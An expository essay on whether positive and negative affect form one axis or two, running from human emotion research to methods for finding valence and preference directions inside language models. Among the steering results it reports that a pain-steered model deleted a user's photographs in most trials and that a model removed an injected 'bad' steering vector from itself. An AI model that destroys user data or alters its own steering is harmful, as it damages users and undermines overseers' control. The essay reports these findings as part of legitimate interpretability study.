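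Most people in the comparison groups felt happy or sad but not both, as the bipolar model predicts. Larsen and colleagues think that coactivation is unpleasant and unstable, and that feelings therefore usually settle at one end of the scale.

### At once or in turns

A person who answers yes to both questions may have switched between happiness and sadness while filling in the survey, or may be describing a situation with happy and sad parts rather than a mixed feeling. When Larsen and colleagues asked other students to describe a time they had felt both at once, one said he was happy when he hit a home run but then had a sad summer because he had broken his leg running the bases.

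The questions may also prompt the feelings. Someone who has just graduated can think of reasons to be happy when asked about happiness, and reasons to be sad when asked about sadness a moment later. Larsen and colleagues reply that daily life also contains both kinds of reason, yet few people report both feelings on an ordinary day. This only partly answers the objection, because graduation gives people far more vivid reasons than an ordinary day does. The order of the questions also affected the answers, but in opposite directions for the two groups. After the film, people were more likely to report both feelings if asked about sadness first (54% against 35%), while graduates were more likely to do so if asked about happiness first (64% against 36%).

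Larsen and McGraw (2011) addressed both objections in *Further Evidence for Mixed Emotions*. In three studies, people continuously reported happiness and sadness while watching a clip. They had one button for each feeling and could press both at once or alternate. They reported more simultaneous happiness and sadness during a bittersweet clip than during a control clip. In three more studies, people answered open-ended questions that mentioned neither feeling, and they still reported more mixed emotions after the bittersweet clip. Both results held among people who had not previously believed that anyone could feel happy and sad at the same time.

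This makes slow switching and leading questions unlikely to be full explanations. Very fast switching is harder to exclude, because someone whose feelings alternate several times a second might hold both buttons down. *Levels of Valence* notes that some researchers doubt that true mixed emotions exist because the available measures are too slow to rule out such switching. In a study with 311 participants, *Individual differences in feelings of certainty surrounding mixed emotions* (2025) found that people were more certain of their feelings when good or bad feelings were strong on their own, and less certain when the two were strong together.

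*Eliciting mixed emotions*, a 2015 meta-analysis of experiments, found consistent evidence that people report good and bad feelings together, whether researchers asked about such feelings in general or about particular emotions. It suggests studying which conditions produce bipolar feelings and which produce mixed ones, much as Cacioppo and colleagues had.

### Looking for good and bad in brain scans

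If good and bad have separate systems in the brain, scans might show where they are. *The Brain Basis of Positive and Negative Affect* (Lindquist, Satpute and colleagues, 2016) pooled 397 imaging studies with 6,827 participants to test three hypotheses. The bipolar hypothesis predicts that some regions become steadily more active as feelings go from bad through neutral to good, or the reverse. The bivalent hypothesis predicts that some regions respond only to good and others only to bad. The "affective workspace" hypothesis holds that the same regions take part in both, and that the same neurons may help represent something good on one occasion and something bad on another.

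The results best supported the workspace hypothesis, since the amygdala, the insula and the ventral striatum (which includes the nucleus accumbens) all responded to both good and bad. At one location in the right amygdala, activity increased in 22% of comparisons between positive and neutral conditions and 21% of comparisons between negative and neutral ones. The left amygdala and left insula responded to both, but more often to bad. No voxel (the small block of tissue that a scanner measures as a unit) responded only to good or only to bad.

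Lindquist and colleagues found only one candidate for the bipolar hypothesis, an area behind the forehead that covers parts of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate. Activity there differed more between good and bad feelings than between good and neutral ones. They also trained a classifier to tell from the whole pattern of brain activity whether a comparison involved good or bad feelings. It was right 52% of the time, no better than chance.

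These results are evidence against the idea that the amygdala handles bad and the accumbens handles good, but they are weaker evidence against two separate systems in general. Each voxel contains many neurons. In monkeys, some cells in the amygdala respond more to juice and others more to an unpleasant puff of air. If the two kinds of cell are mixed throughout a region, the scan will show the region responding to both. The researchers also could not fully test the bipolar hypothesis, because the database had no comparisons in which activity fell below neutral. And they deliberately left out studies of reward and punishment, where much of the animal evidence for separate systems comes from.

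The shared regions may also partly be responding to arousal, since both good and bad stimuli tend to increase it. *Predicting affective valence using cortical hemodynamic signals* (2018), which used light to measure blood flow near the brain's surface, had the same problem. Its classifiers could distinguish good or bad experiences from neutral ones well, but were poor at distinguishing good from bad.

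Context can even reverse what a brain region does. Lindquist and colleagues describe experiments by Reynolds and Berridge, who disrupted signaling at the front of a rat's nucleus accumbens. The rat behaved as if something were attractive when its surroundings were safe, but the same disruption began to produce defensive behavior when they were threatening. So a brain can reuse the same region with something like the opposite sign. A language model would do roughly the same if it used the Assistant's preference direction to play a sadist. *Dynamic brain connectivity predicts emotional arousal during naturalistic movie-watching* (2025) raises the related possibility that valence has no single neural signature across films because pleasure at witty banter differs from pleasure at a football victory.

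To study mixed feelings, Vaccaro (2023), in *The neuroscience of ambivalent and ambiguous feelings*, scanned people while they watched an animated film about a girl who wants to become an astronaut and whose father dies. Afterwards they watched it again and marked when they had felt good, bad or mixed. Earlier studies had usually averaged brain activity across people and over time, which can hide whether a state holds steady or flips back and forth (Vaccaro, 2024, *Neuroscience is exploring how your brain lets you experience two opposite feelings*).

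The published version of the experiment had 27 participants, according to Neuroscience News' *Unique Brain Activity in Mixed Emotions*. The insula had consistent patterns for good and for bad feelings, but not for mixed ones. The anterior cingulate and ventromedial prefrontal cortex had consistent patterns for all three. Lindquist and colleagues found these same two areas to be the best candidate for a bipolar region. The findings are compatible because a region's overall activity, which is a single number, could rise steadily from bad to good while its pattern of activity across voxels also differs for mixed feelings.

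Vaccaro takes this result as a strong case against the idea that people merely switch between feeling good and feeling bad, but concedes that whether they feel both at once may never be completely testable. Scanners measure changes in blood flow over seconds, so rapid alternation between a good state and a bad one would blur into a steady pattern of its own. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports another reading, that a mixed feeling is a separate emotional experience and not a true mixture. The two-system view would have better support if the mixed pattern were roughly the sum of the good and bad patterns. The experiment has also not yet been replicated.

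### Two systems that act like one

Some theories propose two systems in the brain but only one axis. The psychologist Jeffrey Gray proposed a behavioral approach system that responds to signals of reward, and a behavioral inhibition system that responds to signals of punishment and makes an animal stop and check for danger. Cacioppo and colleagues list him among the theorists who propose two channels, but Gray thought the two systems inhibit each other, so that when one is more active the other is less so. Peter Lang, who developed the set of photographs used in the rating study, went further and held that more activity in the appetitive or aversive system always comes with less in the other.

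If that is right, the second system adds no information. If negativity always equals 10 minus positivity, for example, anyone who knows one can calculate the other, and every pair of values falls on a single line. Cacioppo and colleagues ask why, in that case, evolution would have produced two systems when one would do.

Brains may use two groups of cells for a single scale because neurons can't fire at a negative rate. A cell that fires slowly at rest can speed up a lot to signal something good, but it can slow down only a little to signal something bad. A second group of cells can represent the negative half. The two groups then divide the axis as the "happy" and "sad" scales do, and subtracting one group's activity from the other's recovers the signed value. A language model doesn't need a second channel for this reason, because the numbers in its residual stream can be negative.

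Daw, Kakade and Dayan (2002) built a model of this sort in *Opponent Interactions between Serotonin and Dopamine*. Bursts of dopamine are widely thought to signal prediction errors, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Daw and colleagues speculated that bursts of serotonin do the same for punishment. In their model, the steady levels of the two chemicals have the opposite roles, with serotonin tracking the average rate of reward and dopamine tracking the average rate of punishment. These averages serve as a baseline, so a reward counts for less when rewards are common.

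Parts of the model have not lasted. In 2007 Niv, Daw, Joel and Dayan proposed that steady dopamine tracks the average rate of reward, reversing the role the model had given it. Cohen, Amoroso and Uchida (2015) recorded from serotonin neurons in mice and found signals about both reward and punishment, so serotonin does not signal punishment alone. Boureau and Dayan (2011), in *Opponency Revisited*, found little agreement on what dopamine's opponent is, or whether it has one. They added a second axis, from energetic action to holding back, because an animal sometimes has to act to avoid harm or wait to get a reward. On their account, some of what looks like a system for bad outcomes may instead inhibit action.

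The basic idea of opponency has better support. In *Opponent Control of Reinforcement by Striatal Dopamine and Serotonin*, Cardozo Pinto and colleagues (2025) found that rewards raised dopamine and lowered serotonin in the nucleus accumbens of mice. Blunting either response alone impaired learning modestly, while blunting both impaired it severely. In that region, at least when a reward arrives, two physically separate systems move in opposite directions, as they would if together they represented a single signed value.

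## How could one axis be told from two inside a language model?

Researchers can read and change every number in a language model's residual stream, while psychologists who study mixed feelings have to work from ratings, button presses and blood flow. This access should make it easier to tell one axis from two, but the usual ways of finding a good-bad direction produce a bipolar axis whether or not the model has one.

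### Two directions that look like one

A toy model might have a residual stream with only two numbers per token. Neutral text puts the state at (0, 0), good news at (2, 1) and bad news at (−1, 2). The good and bad directions are at right angles, because 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. Moving the state along the good direction therefore doesn't change its position along the bad direction, so the model can set the two separately.

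A researcher who doesn't know this subtracts the bad average from the good average and gets the difference direction, (3, −1). Adding the two averages gives the sum direction, (1, 3). The scores below aren't divided by the direction's length, since that would only rescale them.

| State | Coordinates | Score on the difference direction | Score on the sum direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
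| Good | (2, 1) | 6 − 1 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Bad | (−1, 2) | −3 − 2 = −5 | −1 + 6 = 5 |
| Good and bad together | (1, 3) | 3 − 3 = 0 | 1 + 9 = 10 |

On the difference direction, good scores +5, bad scores −5, and neutral and mixed both score 0. This direction looks like a bipolar scale and would separate good news from bad without error, but it can't distinguish mixed from neutral. Only the sum direction can, because mixed scores 10 on it and neutral scores 0.

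Psychometricians call this the "ambivalence-indifference problem". *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to measure positivity *P* and negativity *N* separately and calculate an index, (*P* + *N*)/2 − |*P* − *N*|. The funny, cruel sketch from the first section has *P* = 4 and *N* = 4, so its index is 4. The index is 0 for the alphabetical list and −2 for the purely good comic story.

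Most published valence directions are difference directions. Berg and Kaiser built theirs this way, so their "bad" injection is the "good" one with its sign flipped. In the imaginary model, adding the difference direction (3, −1) to the bad state gives (2, 1), which is the good state. So if steering turns gloomy text cheerful, that isn't evidence that gloom and cheer share an axis.

Sum directions are less common than difference directions. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) builds one by averaging over both poles and subtracting the average for neutral sentences. It also tests the ordinary difference vector on sentiment in Gemma-2-2B. The win ratio was 0.64 on positive prompts but 0.16 on negative ones, because adding the vector suppresses the negative pole. This would happen whether the model had one axis or two.

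### A cosine of −1 for free

A better-looking kind of evidence is a cosine near −1 between a direction for good and a direction for bad. But each direction has to start somewhere, and the starting point can decide the result. Suppose researchers have equal numbers of good and bad texts and measure both classes from their joint mean. If the class averages are **g** and **b**, the joint mean is (**g** + **b**)/2, and

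good direction = **g** − (**g** + **b**)/2 = (**g** − **b**)/2

bad direction = **b** − (**g** + **b**)/2 = −(**g** − **b**)/2

The cosine is −1 whatever **g** and **b** are. In the imaginary model, the joint mean is (0.5, 1.5), so the directions are (1.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, 0.5), even though good and bad are at right angles when measured from neutral. The directions for texts about cheese and texts about railways would also be exactly opposite. Unequal class sizes don't change this, because the joint mean still lies on the line between the two averages.

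With more classes the artefact is weaker but doesn't disappear. Class averages measured from their overall mean must add up to zero, so they tend to point away from one another. If there are *K* averages of equal length, the mean cosine between pairs is −1/(*K* − 1), which is −1 for two classes, −0.5 for three and about −0.14 for eight. *Neural Collapse Terminus* (2023) gives this as the lowest cosine that *K* vectors can all have with one another. Deep classifiers approach that limit late in training, according to *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020).

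Emotion vectors can look bipolar just because of how they are computed. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) measures each of eight emotions from the average of the other seven, which gives the same direction as measuring it from the average of all eight. If every emotion in such a set is either pleasant or unpleasant, the sum of the pleasant vectors must be the exact opposite of the sum of the unpleasant ones. The averages of the two groups will therefore always show perfect bipolarity.

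Researchers currently use both baselines. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) measured 21 emotions relative to their overall mean in its main analysis and relative to neutral stories in another. When eight details of the second kind of extraction were changed, including the centring, the correlations between the resulting emotion maps were only about 0.02 to 0.03. The other seven changes may explain most of the mismatch, but directions from studies that use different methods clearly aren't interchangeable.

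Researchers can measure the good and bad directions separately, each relative to neutral text. The method then doesn't fix the cosine between the two directions at −1, so a value near −1 is evidence that they form one axis.

A value near 0 is harder to interpret, because good and bad texts may both differ from neutral ones simply by being emotional. Let *v* be the length of the part that reverses between good and bad, and *e* the length of the part they share, at right angles to it. Then

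cosine = (*e*² − *v*²) / (*e*² + *v*²)

If the two parts are equally long, the cosine is 0. The PANAS scales had the same problem, because a shared component of arousal hid an opposition in valence. The imaginary model also fits this description, since its good and bad states are (0.5, 1.5) plus or minus (1.5, −0.5). The model could have separate systems for good and bad, or one valence axis and one arousal axis. Geometry can't distinguish these descriptions, just as it couldn't distinguish the psychologists' two pairs of axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with a code for two features that keeps all its information when rotated by 45 degrees.

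Researchers can reduce the shared part by matching neutral texts to emotional ones in length, vividness and point of view. But a reference chosen for another purpose can remove the pleasantness or unpleasantness they want to compare. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) steered models along a pain direction measured from matched texts about other unpleasant states, such as fear and sadness, rather than from neutral texts. This helps to isolate pain from those states, but subtracting them probably also removes much of pain's unpleasantness. The cosine between this direction and one for joy would therefore be weak evidence about whether joy and pain are opposites.

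Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a layout much like the imaginary model's. Their maps of emotions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B are V-shaped, with neutral near the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. Choi and Weber interpret the V as valence and arousal, since strong feelings of either kind tend to involve more arousal.

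The distance between two emotions was how accurately a classifier could tell them apart, and accuracy can't exceed 100%. It averaged above 90% in Gemma, which left little room for joy to be twice as far from sadness as from neutral, so emotions that lie on a straight line could appear to form a V. The main results also hold with cosine distances, so the ceiling is probably not the whole explanation.

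### One axis split in two

Other tools have the opposite bias. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is called a "feature", and researchers work out its meaning from the texts that activate it. In the most common designs, a feature's strength cannot be negative.

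Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, point out that such an autoencoder needs two features, pointing in opposite directions, to cover a single signed axis. They give positive and negative sentiment as an example. If *z* is the model's position on the axis,

pleasant feature = max(*z*, 0)  and  unpleasant feature = max(−*z*, 0)

These formulas are the same as those for the "happy" and "sad" rating scales that start at "not at all". If *z* followed a bell curve centered on zero, a single axis would again produce a correlation of about −0.467. Finding one feature for delight and another for dread is therefore no evidence of two systems. More informative checks would be whether the two features' directions are far from opposite and whether both are ever active on the same token.

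Zhu and colleagues' alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the strongest features regardless of sign. One of its features is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". In tests on four language models, AbsTopK generally reconstructed activations more accurately than two standard designs, as one would expect if many of the models' own axes are signed. But in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the same change reduced errors by 30–40% on synthetic data and increased them on activations from both real models tested.

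While an ordinary autoencoder can split one axis into two features, a signed one can combine two unrelated features into one axis. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained another signed design and checked its features in a blinded audit. The two sides of a feature rarely had meanings that could be named as opposites. For example, a signed feature might respond to praise on one side and to French street names on the other because the two seldom appear together.

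### Two features stored on one line

Models themselves may combine features like this. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in tiny networks that compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then try to recover the list. With two features and one number, a network can keep either feature and drop the other, or store both as opposites:

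stored number = good − bad

The network recovers good from a positive number and bad from a negative one. This works as long as only one of the two is present. If both are present at full strength, the stored number is 0 and the network recovers neither.

The trade is worthwhile when features are rare. If two features are each active in 5% of inputs, independently of each other, both are active in only 0.25%. The trade is better still for features that occur together less often than chance, as good and bad do in ordinary text. Öhman and Mohammad (2026), in *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, analyzed how people had labeled the emotions in Reddit comments. Only 3.84% of emotional judgments combined a positive emotion with a negative one, compared with 9.31% expected if people had combined labels at random.

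But a model that ignored the mixed cases would make more errors. Öhman and Mohammad also used emotion labels to predict whether tweets were positive or negative overall. Tweets with both positive and negative emotion labels were only 9.0% of those with a clear polarity, but they accounted for 54.8% of the wrong predictions. Mixed judgments were also more common for longer comments, rising from 1.08% for the shortest fifth to 6.04% for the longest. Representing good and bad separately may therefore help a model that has to continue long documents.

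Whether a network stores features as opposites also depends on how many dimensions it has for them. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 12 features with correlations arranged in a circle. Networks with fewer than six dimensions kept the circle, and those with six to ten stored the features as opposite pairs. With 12 dimensions, they stored each feature at right angles to the rest. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, the less important features were the first to overlap. Good and bad are common and useful for predicting text, so a large model may well have room for both, and we can't assume it stores them as opposites, though it might.

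Prieto and colleagues also distinguish features that mark whether something is present from features that encode a value, such as a city's position on a map. If a model has one valence axis in the full sense, it encodes valence as a value, like longitude. If it has instead put separate detectors for good and bad on one line, the result will look the same at that layer, and later layers that work from the position on that line can't recover whether both detectors were active. The difference would be visible in earlier layers, where both can still be active.

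### Five tests

No single measurement avoids all these problems, but several together can separate the hypotheses. In the table, each direction starts from neutral text.

| Test | If good and bad share one axis | If they are two systems |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the good and bad directions | Close to −1 | Well short of −1, and near 0 if they are fully separate |
| Inputs that are both good and bad | Same position as neutral | High on both the good and the bad direction |
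| Steering away from good, starting at neutral | Produces signs of bad | Removes signs of good without producing signs of bad |
| Removing the good direction | The model loses bad too | The model keeps bad |
| Layers where good and bad have their effects | The same | Possibly different |

**Mixed inputs** need a control for arousal, because a mixed text might score high on the sum direction just because it is intense. Comparing it with a very good text, say at (4, 2), isn't enough. That text also scores 10 on the sum direction, but it scores 10 on the difference direction too, so the two are easy to tell apart on either hypothesis. Researchers also need texts that are stirring without being good or bad. Surprising texts are a natural choice, since Öhman and Mohammad found almost no link between surprise and whether a tweet is positive or negative. If surprising texts have the same position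 as mixed ones, the second dimension is probably arousal.

**One-sided steering** can mislead if choice is the only outcome measured. Suppose later layers in the imaginary model choose by the score on the difference direction. Subtracting the good direction from neutral gives (−2, −1), which scores −5, the same as bad news. Subtracting the good direction and adding the bad one would then have the same effect on choice, even though the model has separate directions for good and bad. The test also needs to measure outcomes tied to only one side, such as warnings or expressions of dread.

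An asymmetry in behavior isn't enough to show that there are two axes either. When Berg and Kaiser let one model control its own steering, it regularly removed a "bad" injection but didn't seek out a "good" one. Both injections used the same vector, so a single axis with a stronger response at the bad end could explain the result.

**Removal** means subtracting a state's projection onto a direction, usually at every layer and token, so that the model can no longer use that direction. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, found a valence direction by averaging activations for each of nine emotion categories and taking the line along which the averages varied most. Removing it lowered accuracy at classifying film-review sentiment by 5.5 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and by 37.2 points, to about 50%, in Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points.

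This is strong evidence that the models use the direction, but not that they have only one. In the imaginary model, removing the difference direction moves good and bad to the same point, (0.5, 1.5), so a model with two systems would also fail. Removing the good direction, (2, 1), is more informative because it leaves the bad state unchanged, whereas it would erase both states if they shared a line.

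**Location by layer** requires activation patching, or copying activations from one run of a model into another to see where they change the output. *Negative Before Positive* took activations from sentences about being accepted to or rejected from a PhD program and patched them into the same neutral sentence about an email from the program. Because the baseline is shared, any difference between the two conditions has to come from the good or bad news.

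The outcome measure is weaker. It compares the probability of words such as "congratulations" with the probability of words on a "negative" list, which includes "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary" and "received" alongside "sorry". It may therefore distinguish warm words from neutral ones more than good from bad. Even a clear difference in depth could mean only that a model detects "rejected" in earlier layers than it detects good news, and that both then feed into a single value.

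### The same direction but different machinery

The cosine between two directions measures how closely they align in activation space, but not how the model uses them. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering towards one behavior changes others in three models. The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine is the same in either order, so it could not have predicted both effects.

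Similar directions can also have very different effects. Ferrara describes pain and sadness as close neighbors in activation space. Qwen2.5-32B, steered along each with vectors of equal length, had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials under pain and 16–29% under sadness, a difference that a single score for "bad" would not capture.

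A direction that detects a concept may not control it. Radwan could read valence in Qwen and Gemma models but couldn't steer their text by adding the direction, though adding it did steer Llama and Mistral models. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions that line up with examples of a concept but reliably suppress it when added.

When a network stores two features as opposites, steering can control a feature that monitoring misses entirely. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained an autoencoder on a small artificial network and found five pairs of opposite features in which both features shared one dictionary entry. One feature in each pair never activated the entry, so monitoring the entry would have missed that feature, but steering through the entry still controlled it.

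A model can also use two separate directions to make one choice. In the imaginary model, good and bad are at right angles, but a later layer scores tasks on the difference direction, which combines them. Researchers can test for this by injecting both directions at once. If the effects on choice cancel while the model's other responses still differ from neutral, the model has kept good and bad separate up to that point and combined them only to choose.

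## Does one direction carry a model's preferences?

The preference vector that Gilg and colleagues found is the best candidate so far for a single axis of preference in a language model. They fitted it to utilities inferred from choices, so what we can learn from the vector depends partly on how they turned choices into utilities.

### From choices to utilities

The method comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as how good handwriting is or how serious a crime is. Thurstone recommended in *The Measurement of Value* that people be shown two samples at a time and asked which is better, because people differ in how freely they use superlatives. His formula in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* applies when people aren't allowed to answer "equal". Each sample has an average position on a scale, and the impression it makes varies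 around that average each time. The further apart two samples are on the scale, the more consistently people choose the better one.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked the models which of two they would prefer. They put each question in both orders, since a model may favor whichever option comes first. In their version of Thurstone's formula, the utility of an outcome *x* follows a bell curve with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), so

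P(*x* chosen over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is 0.84. The researchers fit the means and variances to the observed choices, and people usually call an option's mean its utility.

For example, suppose the denominator is always 1, and a model chooses a comic story over an alphabetical list 84% of the time and the list over a scam advertisement 93% of the time.

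| Pair | Gap in utility | Predicted choices of the first task |
|---|---|---|
| Story and list | 1.0 | 84% |
| List and scam | 1.5 | 93% |
| Story and scam | 2.5 | 99.4% |

The first two gaps come from the data, and the third is a prediction. If the model chooses the story over the scam about 99% of the time, one scale is enough for these three tasks. If it does so only 70% of the time, no set of three utilities will reproduce all three percentages.

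The clearest evidence that a single scale doesn't fit is a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. A model that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples. Mazeika and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of triples for the largest models.

Six thousand tasks make about 18 million pairs, but researchers don't need to test them all. They concentrate on pairs whose estimated utilities are close and whose tasks have had few comparisons so far. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on Gilg and colleagues' project, used about 15 comparisons per task. When Gilg and colleagues repeated the measurement three times, the new utilities correlated with the old ones at 0.94.

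Utilities describe a model's choices but may predict little about its other behavior, such as how hard it works for outcomes it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had judges compare the quality of models' work on the high-utility and low-utility sides of 8,400 pairs, without knowing which was which. More than half the pairs were ties, and the main result was null, even though the gaps in utility were often large.

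### A scale without a zero

As with the story and the scam in the first section, adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change any predicted choice. Multiplying every mean and every spread by 10 doesn't either. The choices therefore determine the order of the tasks and the relative sizes of the gaps between their utilities, but not where attraction ends and aversion begins.

Thurstone knew about this problem and proposed a way around it. He asked several hundred people which of various birthday presents they would prefer, and also whether they would rather have gifts A and B together or gift C alone. If the value of two gifts is the sum of their separate values, the answers locate zero. Let *k* be the amount that researchers must add to each fitted utility to get its true value. Then

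μ(A and B) + *k* = [μ(A) + *k*] + [μ(B) + *k*]

*k* = μ(A and B) − μ(A) − μ(B)

If a book has a fitted utility of 2, a scarf 3 and the two together 8, then *k* is 3, and adding it to each fitted utility gives the true values of 5, 6 and 11. Adding a gift with a negative true value would make any bundle worse.

The same test could show whether a scam repels a language model or just attracts it less than other tasks do. If it repels the model, a story plus a scam should rank below the story alone. The test would have to account for effort, since a model might avoid the pair just because two tasks are more work than one. Gilg and colleagues' utilities come only from choices between single tasks, so they can't provide a zero point that separates tasks that attract the model from tasks that repel it.

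The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* does report a zero point, for a related measure of how good or bad various interactions are for a model. Positive personal reflection scores highest, at +2.30, and users' attempts to jailbreak the model score lowest, at −1.63. The paper also reports that models try to end bad experiences when they can, and behavior of this sort would make a negative score mean more than a low rank. Interactions can score below zero without being harmful. Tedious tasks score −0.33, and writing low-grade text for search engines scores −1.17, slightly worse than assisting deception or fraud at −1.13.

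Utilities also can't represent ambivalence. If the good and bad in the funny, cruel sketch cancel exactly, the sketch gets the same utility as the alphabetical list, and researchers couldn't tell the two apart by collecting more choices of this kind.

Variance measures how inconsistent the choices are, so it can miss the separate good and bad values that the mean leaves out, even though Thurstone expected ambiguous items to have a wider spread. If a model always gives the sketch +4 for humor and −4 for cruelty, the total is zero every time, so the variance can be small. A vaguely worded task could have a large variance without being either good or bad.

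A good fit shows that one number per task can summarize a language model's choices. But the method always gives researchers only one number to look for inside the model.

### From utilities to a direction

Gilg and colleagues asked models to choose between tasks and then do the one they chose, so that a choice had at least a small consequence. Their 6,000 tasks came from five collections: real conversations with ChatGPT, everyday instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that set one value against another. They used 4,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to tune it and 1,000 to test it.

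For the probe, the researchers showed the model each task by itself and recorded the activations at the end-of-turn token, a marker that closes the user's message. By then the model has processed the whole task but hasn't started to answer.

The 5,376 numbers in Gemma's residual stream outnumber the 4,000 tasks available for fitting. With so many weights, an ordinary linear probe could match almost any set of utilities perfectly, including random ones. Gilg and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. It chooses **w** and b to minimize

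Σ (μᵢ − **w** · **x**ᵢ − b)² + α‖**w**‖²

The first term is the total squared error over the tasks, and the second grows with the length of the weight vector. A larger α gives a simpler probe that fits the training tasks less closely. The exact value of α mattered little here, as the correlation on the tuning tasks was 0.865, 0.870 and 0.862 for α values of 1,000, 4,642 and 21,544.

The important test uses tasks left out of the fitting and utilities from a separate round of choices. The table gives the correlation between the probe's predictions and those utilities.

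| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| New tasks on a topic left out of the fitting | 0.834 | 0.872 |

The probe accounts for about 75% of the variation in Gemma's utilities and 89% in Qwen's (the squares of the correlations in the top row). Even a perfect probe would have a correlation below 1, because the utilities contain noise. If repeated measurements of the utilities correlate at 0.94, the highest correlation a probe could reach is about √0.94, or 0.97.

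The second row matters because the models like some topics much more than others. Gemma strongly prefers mathematics and fiction, and strongly avoids harmful requests. A probe could therefore do well by recognizing a task's topic and predicting that topic's average utility. Gilg and colleagues sorted the tasks into 14 topics, fitted the probe on 13 and tested it on the other, repeating this for each topic. A probe that had learned only that the model likes mathematics could not predict the utilities of cookery tasks, yet the correlations fell only modestly.

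Some descriptive features, such as clarity or difficulty, apply to any topic. To test how much of a task's utility its content could explain, Gilg and colleagues fitted a second probe to the output of a text encoder, a model that turns a passage into a list of numbers summarizing its meaning. The probes on Gemma and Qwen outperformed the encoder probe, by a wider margin on unseen topics. In the earlier report, the probe on a much smaller encoder scored 0.35 on unseen topics, compared with 0.82 for the probe on Gemma.

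The earlier report also tested Gemma before post-training, when it could only continue documents. Its activations predicted the finished assistant's utilities on unseen topics at 0.63. Much of the information behind the preference vector is therefore present before the model has an Assistant character. The model at this stage may represent what the writer or character in a document would value, or it may have descriptive features that happen to correlate with those values.

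The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, though nobody fitted it to do so. Gilg and colleagues took 500 of each, limited to facts that both models had learned, and either prompted the model to produce them or presented them as its own answers. The average scores for true and false statements were about 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves, the vector would score a random true statement above a random false one about 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% in Qwen.

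This is a surprising result for a direction fitted to choices between tasks, and it suggests the direction is quite general. But the result isn't strong evidence that the direction represents what the model values, because the text-encoder probe separates truth from falsehood about as well.

### Changing what the model likes

A better test keeps the task the same and changes the model's preferences. Gilg and colleagues added a line to the prompt, such as "You adore cheese", and measured how much this changed both the model's choices and the probe's scores. If the probe's score reflects only the task, a request for a fondue recipe should get the same score with or without the added line.

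The test, which the earlier report describes in detail, used eight subjects, including cats, gardening and rainy weather, with one prompt in favor of each and one against. Changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.95 across tasks on the prompt's subject, and at 0.65 across all tasks.

Scores might rise whenever a task shares a word with the prompt, so Gilg and colleagues also set two preferences against each other. They told the model that it loved cheese but found mathematics tedious, or the reverse, and offered it a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt mentions both subjects but includes no instruction about which preference should take priority. Changes in score still correlated with changes in choice, at 0.88.

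The most fine-grained test used a ten-sentence biography in which only one sentence changed. In one version, the character was fascinated by TED talks on artificial intelligence, and in the other, the character found them painfully dull. The researchers compared the scores of 50 tasks under the two versions. The task matching the changed sentence had the largest rise in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. Both of Qwen's misses involved the same mathematics problem.

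Both versions mention the subject, so a match between words can't explain the result. A descriptive probe could still respond to such a small edit, because "this character would enjoy this task" is itself a description. A reader can work out that Sherlock Holmes would enjoy a murder case without wanting to investigate one. Gilg and colleagues' claim that no descriptive probe would respond is therefore too strong. The experiments show that the direction follows the preferences of whatever character the prompt sets up. Researchers have to intervene on the direction to find out whether it helps produce the model's choices.

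### Pushing one task up and the other down

Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma two tasks, added the preference vector to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracted it on the other's. They did this at layer 23 of 62, scaling the vector to at most 6% of the typical activation length there. On 150 pairs, each shown in both orders, the share of answers that chose the steered task went from about 1% at one extreme of steering to about 99% at the other. The same shift occurred even when one task was harmful and the other benign. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

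The researchers chose the layer using a smaller set of pairs that overlapped slightly with the larger one, and they chose the range of strengths after seeing the results. The exact endpoints are therefore exploratory, but these choices can't explain a swing this large.

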